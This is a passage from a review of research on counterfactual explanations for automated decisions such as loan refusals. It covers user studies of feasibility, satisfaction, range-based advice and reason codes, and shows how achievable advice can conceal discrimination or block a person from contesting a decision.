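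Byrne argues that people consider the same possibilities when they think "because" and when they think "if", but select from them differently. For "because" they look for a strong cause that goes along with the outcome, and for "if" they look for whatever is easiest to replace. Readers of the crash story, for example, say that the drunk driver caused the accident and that it wouldn't have happened on the usual route. Reason codes, the ranked list of features that weighed most in a decision, can therefore differ from a counterfactual for the same refusal without either being wrong.

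### When the easy change is no use

Readers most easily imagine picking the other envelope, which would have taken no effort. In the original experiment this would not have helped, because that envelope also held a nearly impossible problem. In Byrne's version the other sum was easy, but the friend couldn't have known which envelope to pick. "Choose the other one" therefore correctly explains what went wrong but is useless as a rule for next time. More time or a pen would have helped, but only the experimenters could allow either.

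Feasibility therefore requires more than control over a single choice. The person also has to know enough to make the right choice, and the choice has to change the result. The driver in the crash story had full control over the route but no reason to expect a drunk driver on it.

People think of more useful changes when the question is about the future. Ferrante, Girotto and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the past and the future*, gave participants a task that they failed. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* describes the task in one of the two experiments as unscrambling words. Participants mentioned more time or better logic skills when asked how things would have been better, but concentrating more or trying another strategy when asked how things would be better next time.

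The evidence that people focus on things they control is stronger for thoughts about the future than for thoughts about the past. Hammell and Chan (2020), in a *Correction* to their study of a physical task, report that 14 people who thought about their next attempt produced on average 5.2 thoughts about things they controlled and 0.8 about things they didn't. For 14 people who thought about their past attempt, the averages were 4.2 and 2.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were too small to settle whether thoughts about the past favor either kind.

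A bank that wants to learn which changes its applicants could make will probably get more useful answers by asking "What could you change before you apply again?" than by asking "What would have got you the loan?" The second question invites complaints about the bank's conditions, which may be justified but don't give a search program limits it can use.

### What goes with satisfaction

Several research groups have shown people finished advice and asked what they think of it. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed the largest set of such ratings discussed here. 206 people each judged 30 counterfactuals, and the researchers kept 196 people's ratings after checks for inattention. One scenario concerns a divorced woman of 31 who left education after high school, works 20 hours a week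 and earns less than average. To earn more than average, she "must" get a bachelor's degree. The researchers took the scenarios from the output of existing programs and altered some so that the set would include both good and bad explanations.

Raters gave each scenario a mark for overall satisfaction and for seven separate qualities, mostly on a scale from 1 to 6. *Feasibility* meant that the changes were realistic and open to action. *Trust* meant a belief that the changes would bring about the result, which is validity as the rater perceives it. Domnich and colleagues then fitted a linear formula that predicts satisfaction from the other marks:

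$$\text{satisfaction} \approx 0.18 + 0.36\cdot\text{feasibility} + 0.36\cdot\text{trust} + 0.17\cdot\text{completeness} + \dots$$

The formula predicts a 0.36-point difference in satisfaction for a one-point difference in feasibility when all other ratings are equal. The remaining qualities had weights between −0.07 and 0.08. The formula accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and a version tested on scenarios not used to fit it accounted for about 72%.

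The paper's other results suggest that a developer who makes advice more feasible won't necessarily make people more satisfied. When Domnich and colleagues removed feasibility and trust from the formula, the remaining qualities still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. The weight of completeness rose from 0.17 to 0.41, consistency from 0.07 to 0.32, and fairness from 0.02 to 0.18. Weights rise like this when ratings overlap, so that one can replace another in the formula. In a separate analysis, five of the seven qualities, including feasibility and trust, largely rose and fell together. Domnich and colleagues take this to mean that people form one general impression of an explanation and don't cleanly separate its qualities.

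If so, satisfaction may raise the ratings for feasibility as much as feasibility raises satisfaction, since someone who likes a suggestion for any reason may rate it higher on everything. Some raters also gave high ratings throughout and others low ones, which makes all the ratings correlate even if no quality affects any other. Testing whether feasibility causes satisfaction would take an experiment that varies only how feasible the advice is.

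Byrne reports that people rate counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, even though both improve their predictions of an AI system's decisions equally, so satisfaction with an explanation is not the same as understanding.

### Five refusal letters

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, came closer to such an experiment because they varied the explanations themselves. Their 138 participants imagined that they had applied to five banks for a loan to buy a house, and that an AI system at each bank had turned them down. They read the five refusal letters in random order. One letter contained no explanation. Two gave a reason, either an insufficient bank balance or insufficient monthly income. The other two gave advice. One said that approval would be more likely with 10% more monthly income, and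 the other said that it would be more likely with a 10% smaller loan.

After each letter, participants rated how actionable the explanation was, how attractive the bank was and how fair the decision was. They also rated *informational justice* (whether the explanation was reasonable) and *procedural justice* (whether the procedure was free of bias). The scales ran from 1 to 5. The figures below are differences in points, and those in brackets are not statistically significant.

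| Comparison | Actionability | Attractiveness of the bank | Fairness | Informational justice | Procedural justice |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Any explanation, compared with none | +1.71 | +0.87 | +1.05 | +1.42 | +0.71 |
| Advice, compared with a reason | +0.63 | +0.38 | +0.32 | +0.42 | +0.10 |
| "Borrow less", compared with "earn more" | +0.39 | −0.20 | (+0.16) | (+0.06) | (0.00) |

Giving any explanation produced the biggest gain. Advice did better than a bare reason on every measure, though only barely on procedural justice. The same people read all the letters in random order, so the letters must have caused these differences, but it is less clear which part of the letters did so. Langer and Valera point out that the advice also contained more information about how the system worked, so people may have liked it because they felt they understood more. In addition, one of the letters with a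 reason mistakenly mentioned the bank balance instead of the loan amount, so the reasons and the advice did not concern the same pair of features.

Langer and Valera expected "borrow less" to do better than "earn more" throughout, because most people can ask for a smaller loan more easily than they can get a pay rise. Participants agreed that "borrow less" was more actionable, but they did not find the decision significantly fairer, and they liked the bank less. In hindsight the researchers find this unsurprising, since people ask for a certain amount for a reason. An applicant can easily request a smaller loan, but doing so gives up part of what they wanted, such as enough money to buy a house.

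This result also shows that a correlation between ratings may be of little use to a designer in predicting the effect of different advice. Participants who found the letters more actionable on average also found the banks more attractive, with a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet changing the advice from income to loan amount moved the two ratings in opposite directions.

Langer and Valera mention earlier research in which participants thought it impolite to tell people to raise their income by changing jobs. Changing income by 10% may also be much harder than changing a loan by 10%. They suggest that future studies test features such as the repayment period, and that banks let applicants mark what they can't change.

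None of the participants actually had to earn 10% more or look for a cheaper house. About half had applied for a bank loan before, which made little difference to the results, but remembering an application is different from waiting on one. Langer and Valera expect actionable advice to matter more to people who have actually been refused a loan. It could also matter less, because a real applicant knows whether a 10% pay rise is possible and may find the suggestion insulting. Langer and Valera also warn that people who follow the advice and are still refused could react especially badly. A second refusal remains possible when the letter mentions only a "higher chance" of approval.

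Byrne describes a series of experiments in which participants made a choice instead of giving a rating. They chose between two hypothetical programmes for saving lives from a disease, then learned that an AI system recommended the other one. Only a fifth to a quarter of those who had made the usual choice switched. When the system added that outcomes in earlier cases would have been worse under the participant's option, between a third and nearly half switched. A matching "because" explanation, that earlier outcomes had been good under the recommended option, did not have this effect. Counterfactuals can therefore make a recommendation more persuasive, which is an advantage only when the recommendation is sound.

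### Does the nearest change feel the easiest?

Most search programs minimise distance, on the assumption that people prefer the smallest change. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this by offering people two ways to turn a refused loan into an approved one. The imaginary bank considered income, credit score, type of employment, education and the amount requested. The researchers measured the cost of a change as

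$$\text{cost}(x,x')=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

where $x$ is the applicant's profile, $x'$ the suggested one, $\text{range}_i$ the spread of feature $i$ in the data and $w_i$ the difficulty of changing it. With equal weights this is ordinary proximity. With unequal weights the nearest option may not be the easiest, as for the applicant who found earning $1,000 as hard as repaying $3,000.

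In a pilot study, 20 online workers compared 20 such pairs. One option in each pair was nearer by ordinary proximity, and the other scored better under weights that the researchers had set themselves. People chose the nearer option 64% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that proximity is a poor guide to what people want. That is fair, since chance would give 50%, but their own weights did worse, matching people's choices only 36% of the time. Because the two measures disagreed in every pair, the 64% does not apply to advice in general.

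The participants' comments suggested that one set of weights failed because people disagreed about which features were easy to change. One person would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less. Another ranked the loan amount as the easiest feature to change, while a third ranked it as the hardest.

The main study therefore gave each person separate weights. In a first interview, 41 people, recruited largely through a university and personal contacts, each chose between two options in 25 scenarios. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. It gives every feature a score $\beta$ and assumes that

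$$P(\text{person prefers to change } i \text{ over } j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

If the loan amount scores 1 and income scores 0, the model predicts that this person will choose to change the loan amount 73% of the time. The weight $w_i$ is $-\beta_i$, so features a person changes more readily get lower weights.

In a second interview, each participant saw 15 new pairs in which their personal weights favoured one option and ordinary proximity favoured the other. They chose the option their weights favoured 80% of the time on average, and only two of the 41 chose it in fewer than half of their pairs. This is good evidence that people differ in a stable way and that 25 questions can capture much of the difference. But both interviews asked the same kind of question about imaginary loans, so the weights predict what people will say they prefer. The study did not compare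 the weights with the effort a change really takes.

Choudhury and colleagues also looked for limits on the changes participants would accept. When a participant preferred to raise income from $5,000 to $5,500 a month, the interviewer raised the target to $6,000, then $6,500 and so on, until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. Every participant had such limits, as anyone would if the demand kept growing, but their reasons are more informative. One participant ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments, and another ruled out a rise of more than 20% because it would require a new job. Proximity does not account for these limits, but a search program can treat them as fixed constraints.

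Round numbers made no difference. Participants were as willing to accept a target like $5,766.01 as one like $5,800.

The researchers combined their findings in a two-stage model in which people first discard any option that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the least demanding remaining option according to their own weights. Only 32 of the 369 scenarios from the second interview had two acceptable options, and the model correctly predicted the choice in 27 of them (84%). The researchers acknowledge that they tested the model on the same data that had inspired it.

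### Advice to grow older

People do not always find a program's advice more practical when the program respects limits on what can change. *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) compared the original method of Wachter and colleagues with CARE, a later program that keeps suggestions close to real cases, changes linked features together and obeys limits set by the user. In this study, the limits kept gender and race the same and allowed age only to increase. The 135 respondents read about "Charlie", whom a model had predicted either to earn less than $50,000 a year or to fail a school course. They judged CARE's suggestions first and then the older method's.

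At the end, 113 participants said they preferred CARE and 22 preferred the older method. CARE also did better on every separate question with a rating scale or set answers, including whether Charlie could realistically act on the suggestions. But the comparison was uneven, because CARE offered five suggestions and the older method offered one, and everyone saw CARE first. Participants may have preferred CARE partly because it gave them several suggestions to choose from.

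The results also differed between the two cases. For the school course, CARE did significantly better on all of those questions. For income, it did significantly better only on the number and variety of its suggestions, and the older method scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on realism. Spreitzer and colleagues noticed that the older method often changed only Charlie's age. It made Charlie younger in the school data, which is impossible, and older in the income data. They suggest that respondents were content with the income suggestions because people get older without doing anything.

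"Be older" is realistic because Charlie will get older, but Charlie can't do anything to make that happen sooner. Asking whether someone "could realistically act upon" a suggestion was apparently too vague to distinguish changes that will happen anyway from changes a person can make. It would be more precise to ask what Charlie should do and by when.

Respondents were also judging a stranger's prospects, as the readers in the envelope experiments were. OECS gives the gap between players and readers as a reason to doubt that findings from such stories apply to people's own lives. Even with at most a small prize to lose, the players thought about the time limit and the missing calculator. A real Charlie who has just failed a course could well be thinking about the exam, while all the suggestions are about Charlie.

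## Whether achievable advice helps people understand and succeed

Someone can understand an automated system and still not get what they want from it. For example, a student who cannot get a visa because of their birthplace may predict very well which other students will get one. An applicant can also get a loan by repaying exactly the debt mentioned in a refusal letter and still have no idea how the bank decides. Researchers therefore measure understanding and success separately. They usually measure understanding by asking people to predict a system's decisions about new cases. They measure success by setting people a goal and recording how many reach it and how fast. It is easy to see why advice that people can carry out might help them reach a goal, but less obvious why it would improve their predictions.

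### Over the limit or under it

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested understanding with a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. The app applies a standard formula to units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person had a full or empty stomach. The 127 participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each answer. One group also saw a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group also saw a causal explanation, for instance that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only the decision. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without any help.

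| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction (8–40) | Trust (8–40) |
|--|--|--|--|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Guessing would get about 50% of answers right. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the group that saw only decisions, but by fewer than four correct answers out of 80. The causal group did not differ significantly from either. Participants were still clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and they trusted the app more when it gave counterfactuals.

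These counterfactuals were not limited to changes a drinker could make, and some changed the person's gender. Participants predicted the app's decisions best when the question drew their attention to gender, whichever explanation they had seen. They also improved with practice on questions about gender and whether the stomach was full or empty, but not on those about units, weight or time. Warren and colleagues think people find features with a few distinct values easier to understand than numbers on a scale. If so, how easily people learn about a feature has little to do with whether anyone can change it.

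Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used the same alcohol app and added an unfamiliar one that judges whether chemicals are safe to handle. The chemical cases were the alcohol cases with new labels, so only people's prior knowledge could make one set harder than the other. In the first of four experiments, 177 participants read 16 decisions with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then predicted the decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but the counterfactuals did not lead to better predictions. Familiarity made more difference to accuracy, with participants getting 66% right for alcohol and 56% for chemicals.

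In the second experiment, 173 new participants imagined that the 16 new cases described themselves, and said whether they would be prepared to drive or handle the chemical. Unlike in the first experiment, those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app's verdict slightly more often than those who had read causal explanations. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are more useful for people's own decisions because people normally use them to prepare for what they will do next.

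That advantage depended on the verdict, however. When the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, participants who had read counterfactuals did better by roughly 15 percentage points. Those who had read causal explanations did better by roughly 8 points when the verdict was bad. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome. After a good verdict, the counterfactual does this by describing what would have put the person over the limit, such as drinking on an empty stomach. The causal explanation does it after a bad verdict, by saying why the person was over the limit.

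People seek recourse after a bad decision, and the explanation in a refusal letter of what would have led to approval resembles the kind of counterfactual that did worse here. But the comparison is loose, because participants only had to decide whether it was safe to go ahead, not find a way to change the verdict.

In the last two experiments, the app got every case wrong, and its explanations were wrong too. Counterfactuals then had no advantage, whether participants predicted the app's decisions or made their own. People agreed with the faulty app in only 42–43% of the alcohol cases, evidently because they relied on what they already knew about drinking. They agreed with it about half the time in the chemical cases, where they had no such knowledge.

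All of these experiments compare "if" explanations with "because" explanations. In Celar and Byrne's materials, both versions concern the same feature of the same case, so readers cannot tell from a difference between them whether advice works better when people can act on it.

### The nearest diet and the typical diet

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people could learn to get good results from a system through trial and error. In their online game, Alien Zoo, players feed a pack of aliens, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows or shrinks depending on how good the diet is. The game lasts 12 rounds, and after every second round players see which diets would have worked better.

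Players are not told how diet affects the pack's growth. More leaves of plant 2 make the pack grow faster, but only if the diet also includes one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 have no effect.

One group saw the closest diet that would have worked better. The other group saw only diets that occurred in the model's training data, which is one way to make a counterfactual plausible. Suppose a player picks only five leaves of plant 2. Adding one leaf of plant 4 is the smallest change that makes plant 2 effective. If that exact diet is missing from the training data, a player in the second group might see one that also adds leaves of plants 1 and 3, and could not tell which addition mattered.

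Kuhl and colleagues expected players to learn more from the plausible diets, but found the opposite. Among the 74 players whose data they kept, those who saw the closest diets had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations (0.8 usually counts as large). These differences are weaker evidence than they appear, because the groups did not differ significantly over the whole game. Each round also multiplies the size of the pack, so good choices made much earlier can leave a player ahead at the end.

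The players with bigger packs were no better at stating the rule. When asked which plants mattered, both groups got about three out of five right, and they rated the feedback as equally useful.

The experiment varied plausibility but not actionability, so this result is weak evidence against realistic advice. Every player could choose any number of leaves of any plant in the next round, so both groups could follow every suggestion immediately. Plausibility also had little to offer in this setting because, as Kuhl and colleagues point out, all diets are equally likely to someone who knows nothing about alien diets. A loan applicant, by contrast, has some idea of what other people earn and owe, and might find a typical profile easier to understand than an odd one.

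### Ranges instead of exact targets

A counterfactual usually gives one value for each feature. An applicant told that an income of $854 would have led to approval does not know whether $800 would have been enough. Some newer methods instead give a range for each feature and guarantee approval if every feature falls within its range. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), the income range for one application was $412 to $1,013.

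The study's 252 participants imagined that an automated system had rejected their loan applications. Half saw single values and half saw ranges, presented in a table, in a sentence or on number lines. They then answered 12 questions about which change would be most likely to get an application approved, whether a given new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application could change least without causing a rejection. Participants who saw ranges answered an average of 9.2 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for those who saw single values. Those who saw ranges also felt that they understood the system better. The format made no significant difference to understanding, though people finished about two minutes faster with number lines than with sentences.

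The way people answered helps explain the very large gap. The explanation stayed on the screen, so people given a range could often check whether a value fell inside it, while those given a single value had to guess. Of the 125 people given a single value, 45 said they judged a new application by how close it was to the suggested one, but being close does not guarantee approval. The questions therefore measured how much people can work out from an explanation while looking at it. This is useful in practice because people rarely hit a target exactly. An applicant whose bank balance fluctuates before reapplying needs to know how much movement is safe.

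Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether the benefit lasts once people can no longer see the explanation. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. Along with the model's estimates, each participant received a range counterfactual, a single-value counterfactual, scores for how much each feature had mattered, or no explanation. Each counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less.

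In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's estimate and the explanation before they guessed the true price. The group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation, but the groups with single values and importance scores did not. The types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so these results do not show that ranges are better than single values, although Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior. The estimated improvement over no explanation was 0.16 standard deviations for ranges and 0.12 for single values, a small difference.

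In the next 20 trials, participants estimated the true price and the model's prediction before seeing the prediction or an explanation. No group did significantly better than any other on either estimate. So the ranges had helped people use a prediction they could see, but there is no sign that the ranges helped them learn to predict the model's output.

In a final set of trials, participants chose between making their own estimate and leaving it to the model. The group with ranges chose the model significantly more often than the group with no explanation, but only when all the facts about the house were visible. Choosing the model was sensible here because it tended to make smaller errors than people did. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not tell whether ranges would also make people rely on an inaccurate model.

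Neither study of ranges tested feasibility. Röber and colleagues applied the same limits to both kinds of counterfactual, such as keeping the postcode fixed, and few owners want to lower their house's value by €50,000. VanNostrand and colleagues deliberately included some changes that would seem to go in the wrong direction, and told participants not to rely on their own assumptions about loans.

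### A timetable the program could not see

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) gave people a goal and varied how well the advice suited their circumstances. Participants played career counsellors to college students who had applied for internships without success. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars for each of four skills. Participants also saw an explanation of a model's decision, presented as feedback from the hiring manager, and a timetable of courses for the next three semesters. Each course added one star, and a student could take up to four courses before applying again.

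The counsellor aimed to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. In the story, speed mattered because these students were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out if they lost their housing. Participants also earned a small bonus for each student who got in, with a larger bonus for faster plans.

The participants could see the timetable, but the model and the program that wrote the explanations had access only to the stars on the résumés. The researchers could therefore create two situations. On some timetables, the student could complete the courses the explanation pointed to in two semesters. On others, those courses took three semesters, although a different set would have got the student accepted after two. A bank that does not know about an applicant's caring duties can give equally unsuitable advice.

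In the main experiment, participants sometimes saw a counterfactual, which gave the stars of the nearest résumé that the model would accept, and sometimes saw reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. One follow-up experiment compared reason codes with a bar chart showing how much each skill counted, and another compared them with two counterfactuals side by side. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 100, 100 and 102 participants in the three experiments.

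The table below shows numbers for the alternative before each slash and for reason codes after it. Effect sizes are in brackets, where 0.1 is usually considered small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The four effects below 0.2 are not statistically significant.

| Alternative to reason codes | Students accepted | Semesters when the advice suits the timetable | Semesters when it clashes |
|--|--|--|--|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% (0.06) | 2.00 / 2.08 (0.38) | 2.90 / 2.47 (0.61) |
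| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% (0.13) | 2.09 / 2.06 (0.08) | 2.62 / 2.52 (0.27) |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% (0.51) | 2.00 / 2.01 (0.10) | 2.95 / 2.36 (0.75) |

The counterfactual did not get more students accepted than reason codes, although Upadhyay and colleagues had expected it to because it describes a résumé that is certain to succeed. It led to slightly faster plans when its advice suited the timetable, but much slower ones when the two clashed. Successful plans then averaged 2.90 semesters, which means that around nine in ten took three semesters, compared with just under half for reason codes.

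Because the model adds up points across skills, a different mix of courses can reach the same score sooner. A star counted for 0.8 points in the most important skill, and for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the others. Suppose a student is 2.1 points short and each course adds one star. A counterfactual might recommend two courses in the top skill and one in the next, which adds up to 2.1. But if the college teaches only one course in the top skill in each of the second and third semesters, and none in the first, that plan takes three semesters. One course in the top skill, two in the next and one in the third also add up to 2.1, and the student might finish them in two semesters.

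Counsellors given the counterfactual see only the slower plan, while those given reason codes see no plan but know which skill to turn to when the best one isn't available soon enough. Participants' comments fit this account. Most of those with a counterfactual copied its recommendation closely. Participants with reason codes mentioned time more often, and many moved down the list when the top skill came too late.

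The semester figures include only successful plans, so an explanation that produces a few fast successes and many failures could look better than it is. A rough calculation suggests that this did not happen in the main experiment. If acceptance rates were about the same on both kinds of timetable, then when the advice clashed, around 40% of all plans based on reason codes got a student accepted within two semesters, compared with about 8% of all plans based on counterfactuals.

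The task suited reason codes in some ways. Participants could improve any of the four skills, and each extra star took one course, so the skill that counted most was also the most productive to improve. At a bank, the top reason for a refusal might be the applicant's age or a past default, and a list of reasons would not show how hard each is to change. The model was also a simple weighted sum, so an extra star in a skill was worth the same to everyone. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that more complex data could change the results. They regard the experiment as proof that counterfactuals can fail in this way, and the evidence supports that more limited claim.

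### More information, and a second example

The bar chart was more detailed than the ranked list, but it got about as many students accepted and led to slightly slower plans when the advice clashed with the timetable. Some participants seem to have paid too much attention to the longest bar, although knowing how much a skill counts only helps if the student can take the course in time. One participant chose two astronomy courses because astronomy counted almost twice as much as the other skills.

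Offering two counterfactuals had a clearer benefit, raising the acceptance rate to 88%, compared with 72% for reason codes. The advantage held on every kind of timetable. This experiment also included timetables where one recommended plan took two semesters and the other took three. Participants usually chose the faster plan, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, against 2.34 with reason codes (an effect of 0.44). When both recommended plans took three semesters, almost everybody followed one of them even though a two-semester plan existed, and some wrote that they had no choice.

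Which explanation is better therefore depends on how long the student can wait. Two counterfactuals give a better chance of admission to a student who can wait three semesters, but a student who will lose their housing after two semesters would do better with reason codes if neither counterfactual fits that timetable. Showing more counterfactuals would make it more likely that one suits the person, but banks and employers may object, because with enough of them people could reconstruct the decision rule or find superficial ways to satisfy it.

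In each of the three experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes. They liked that the counterfactuals were specific and made it easier to choose courses. When the advice clashed with the timetable, that ease was part of the problem, because it gave people little reason to look for another plan. Like the satisfaction ratings in other studies, these preferences are a poor guide to what helps people succeed.

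Of the studies discussed so far, only this one varied how feasible the advice was, and even here the slow plans were possible if the student had three semesters. It is also hard to tell how much of the delay came from the bad fit, because the timetables that clashed with the advice were harder in themselves. Only one of the seven successful course combinations fitted into two semesters on those timetables, compared with all seven on the timetables that suited the advice, and plans based on reason codes also became slower on the clashing timetables.

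Upadhyay and colleagues also never gave the timetable to the program that wrote the explanations. With it, the program could have searched for the two-semester plan. Participants followed counterfactuals so closely that they would probably have adopted that plan, and the disadvantage might have disappeared. The experiment shows that a counterfactual can mislead when the program lacks a relevant fact, but it doesn't show how well counterfactuals work when the program has that fact.

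### When people supply the missing facts

A program can ask users for some of these facts. GAM Coach, a tool that Upadhyay and colleagues consider promising, lets people specify how far each feature may change and how hard it is for them to change. Its users preferred personalised plans to the default ones, but the user studies focused on such opinions and did not test whether the plans worked better.

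In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) measured performance and compared two methods that accept limits from the user: UFCE, which searches within the ranges a person sets, and DiCE, which aims for a varied set of suggestions. Participants played a version of the alien game in which the player looks after a single alien and starts with an unhealthy selection of leaves. The player has limited time to find leaves, so a healthy diet can be out of reach. This brings the game closer to real recourse than the original Alien Zoo, where players could choose any diet freely.

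Of the 101 participants, 70 provided usable data, including 24 who received no explanations. Suffian and colleagues report that UFCE's explanations improved players' performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust. Players also relied significantly more on UFCE's suggestions than on DiCE's.

It is uncertain whether feasibility was the reason. Players could customise the suggestions in both groups, and the two methods search in different ways, so their suggestions may have differed in size or variety as well as in how easily players could carry them out. The groups were also small, with 46 people in total. A cleaner comparison would use the same search method for both groups, include the player's time limit in the search for only one group, and count how many players in each group fed the alien a healthy diet before time ran out.

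## What achievable advice can leave out

A loan applicant whom a bank has refused may want to challenge the decision instead of preparing to reapply. If the bank would have approved someone of another age or ethnicity with the same finances, the applicant has grounds for a complaint and an auditor has evidence of discrimination. A search limited to achievable changes never returns that explanation, because it holds age and ethnicity fixed.

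### A penalty hidden behind good advice

Suppose a second bank uses the earlier formula and the same threshold of 82, but deducts 10 points from applicants in one ethnic group:

$$\text{score} = 2\cdot\text{income} + \text{savings} - \text{debt} - 10\cdot g$$

Here $g$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and the amounts are in thousands of dollars. An applicant from the group has an income of 43, savings of 6 and debt of 10.

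| Case | Score | Decision |
|--|--|--|
| The applicant's actual data | 72 | Refusal |
| Income higher by 5 | 82 | Approval |
| Same finances, outside the group | 82 | Approval |

The bank's letter says that the applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. This is true, and the applicant would need to change only one feature, which they may be able to do. But the extra $5,000 is worth 10 points, so the bank is in effect advising the applicant to earn enough to cancel the deduction. The letter doesn't disclose that people outside the group get the loan without the extra $5,000.

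In the law school experiment by Wachter and colleagues, one black student had an exam score of 28. The nearest input with an average predicted grade had a score of 33.5 and a different race. If race had been fixed, the search would have had to raise the exam score or the earlier grades, and the student would probably have taken the result as ordinary advice to study harder.

Letting the search change ethnicity does not solve the problem, since it will still return the income change if that change is smaller under its distance measure. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) warns that when several changes would each reverse a decision, the owner of a biased model can exploit this by offering only those that don't involve the biased feature.

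Other people would get no advice at all. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023), a paper presenting a software package, notes that telling older bank clients to "grow younger" is useless as advice but reveals age bias. In a demonstration with two features, the search could not reach the desired result when one of them was held fixed. An applicant in that position has nothing to work towards, and so has more reason to want to know which fixed feature prevents the result.

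### Getting a decision revoked

Huang and Grote make the fullest case for showing people changes they cannot make. They argue that the information a person uses to contest a decision only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it doesn't prove one.

In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model rejects a job applicant, Kenji, whom it would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. If the extra year counts as the smaller change, a standard program reports only that, and Kenji may spend a year gaining experience when the fault was the employer's. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it is not the smallest change, because there is no neutral way to measure which change is smallest.

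Advice on recourse assumes that the applicant accepts the decision as sound and that the employer helps with the next attempt. In a dispute their interests conflict, and an employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. Even an honest employer might miss some if it changes only one protected feature at a time. For example, a model that rejects a woman of colour might also reject an otherwise identical white woman or man of colour, but accept an otherwise identical white man. With $n$ protected features that each have one alternative value, there are $2^n-1$ combinations of changes to test, which is 3 for two features and 31 for five.

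Huang and Grote say that the features useful for contesting a decision tend to be different from those useful for recourse. This is convincing for discrimination, but in two of their other examples the same feature is useful for both. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he were not vegan. He could change his diet, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual route from a vegan diet to iron deficiency and fatigue does not apply to him. The achievable counterfactual shows him that the model is probably wrong. Similarly, if a bank tells Aisha that she needed a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, and hers is already below it, she knows that the bank has made a mistake.

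Both examples depend on luck, because another counterfactual might have revealed nothing. For errors in the data, Huang and Grote recommend asking people to check their records. For other disputes, they propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model. They would limit the number of queries, because the answers could reveal private data or allow someone to reconstruct the model.

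People may also need help deciding what to ask. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. Part of the case was a counterfactual showing that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also needed to connect his result to his illness and show that the illness did not affect his work. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help people make such connections, but counterfactuals would then require many more resources than they first appear to.

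### Advice as evidence of fairness

An achievable change can also be evidence that a decision was fair. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) starts from the view that only features plausibly under people's control justify treating them differently. If an applicant would have got a loan after paying off $2,000 of debt, the refusal depended on something they could influence, which is evidence that it was fair. The evidence is weaker if they needed to pay off $5,000, and weaker still if they also needed to change careers.

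Leben cares about whether the person had control in the past. Several recent late payments can therefore justify a refusal, even though nobody can undo them. Leben concludes that a company that denies people credit owes them a justification, because it has blocked an opportunity, but that advice for next time is a kindness it does not owe. This conclusion assumes that the refusal was fair. If the refusal was unfair, offering advice instead of a justification makes matters worse.

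The second bank would pass this first test, since its applicants can influence their income. It would fail Leben's other requirement, that changing an irrelevant feature such as ethnicity would not have produced a better result. A bank can give everyone a way to succeed and still require $5,000 more income from one group, so evidence that people had some control is not enough without evidence that irrelevant features made no difference.

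### Separate explanations for advice and audit

Achievable advice is still worth giving, but it should not double as an audit. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) distinguishes explanations that help people understand unfairness from recommendations that help them act. A bank could send its advice with the results of a fixed test that reruns the application with each protected feature changed, alone and in combination. The applicant in the example would then learn that $5,000 more income would secure the loan next time, and that the bank denied it this time because of how it treated their ethnicity.

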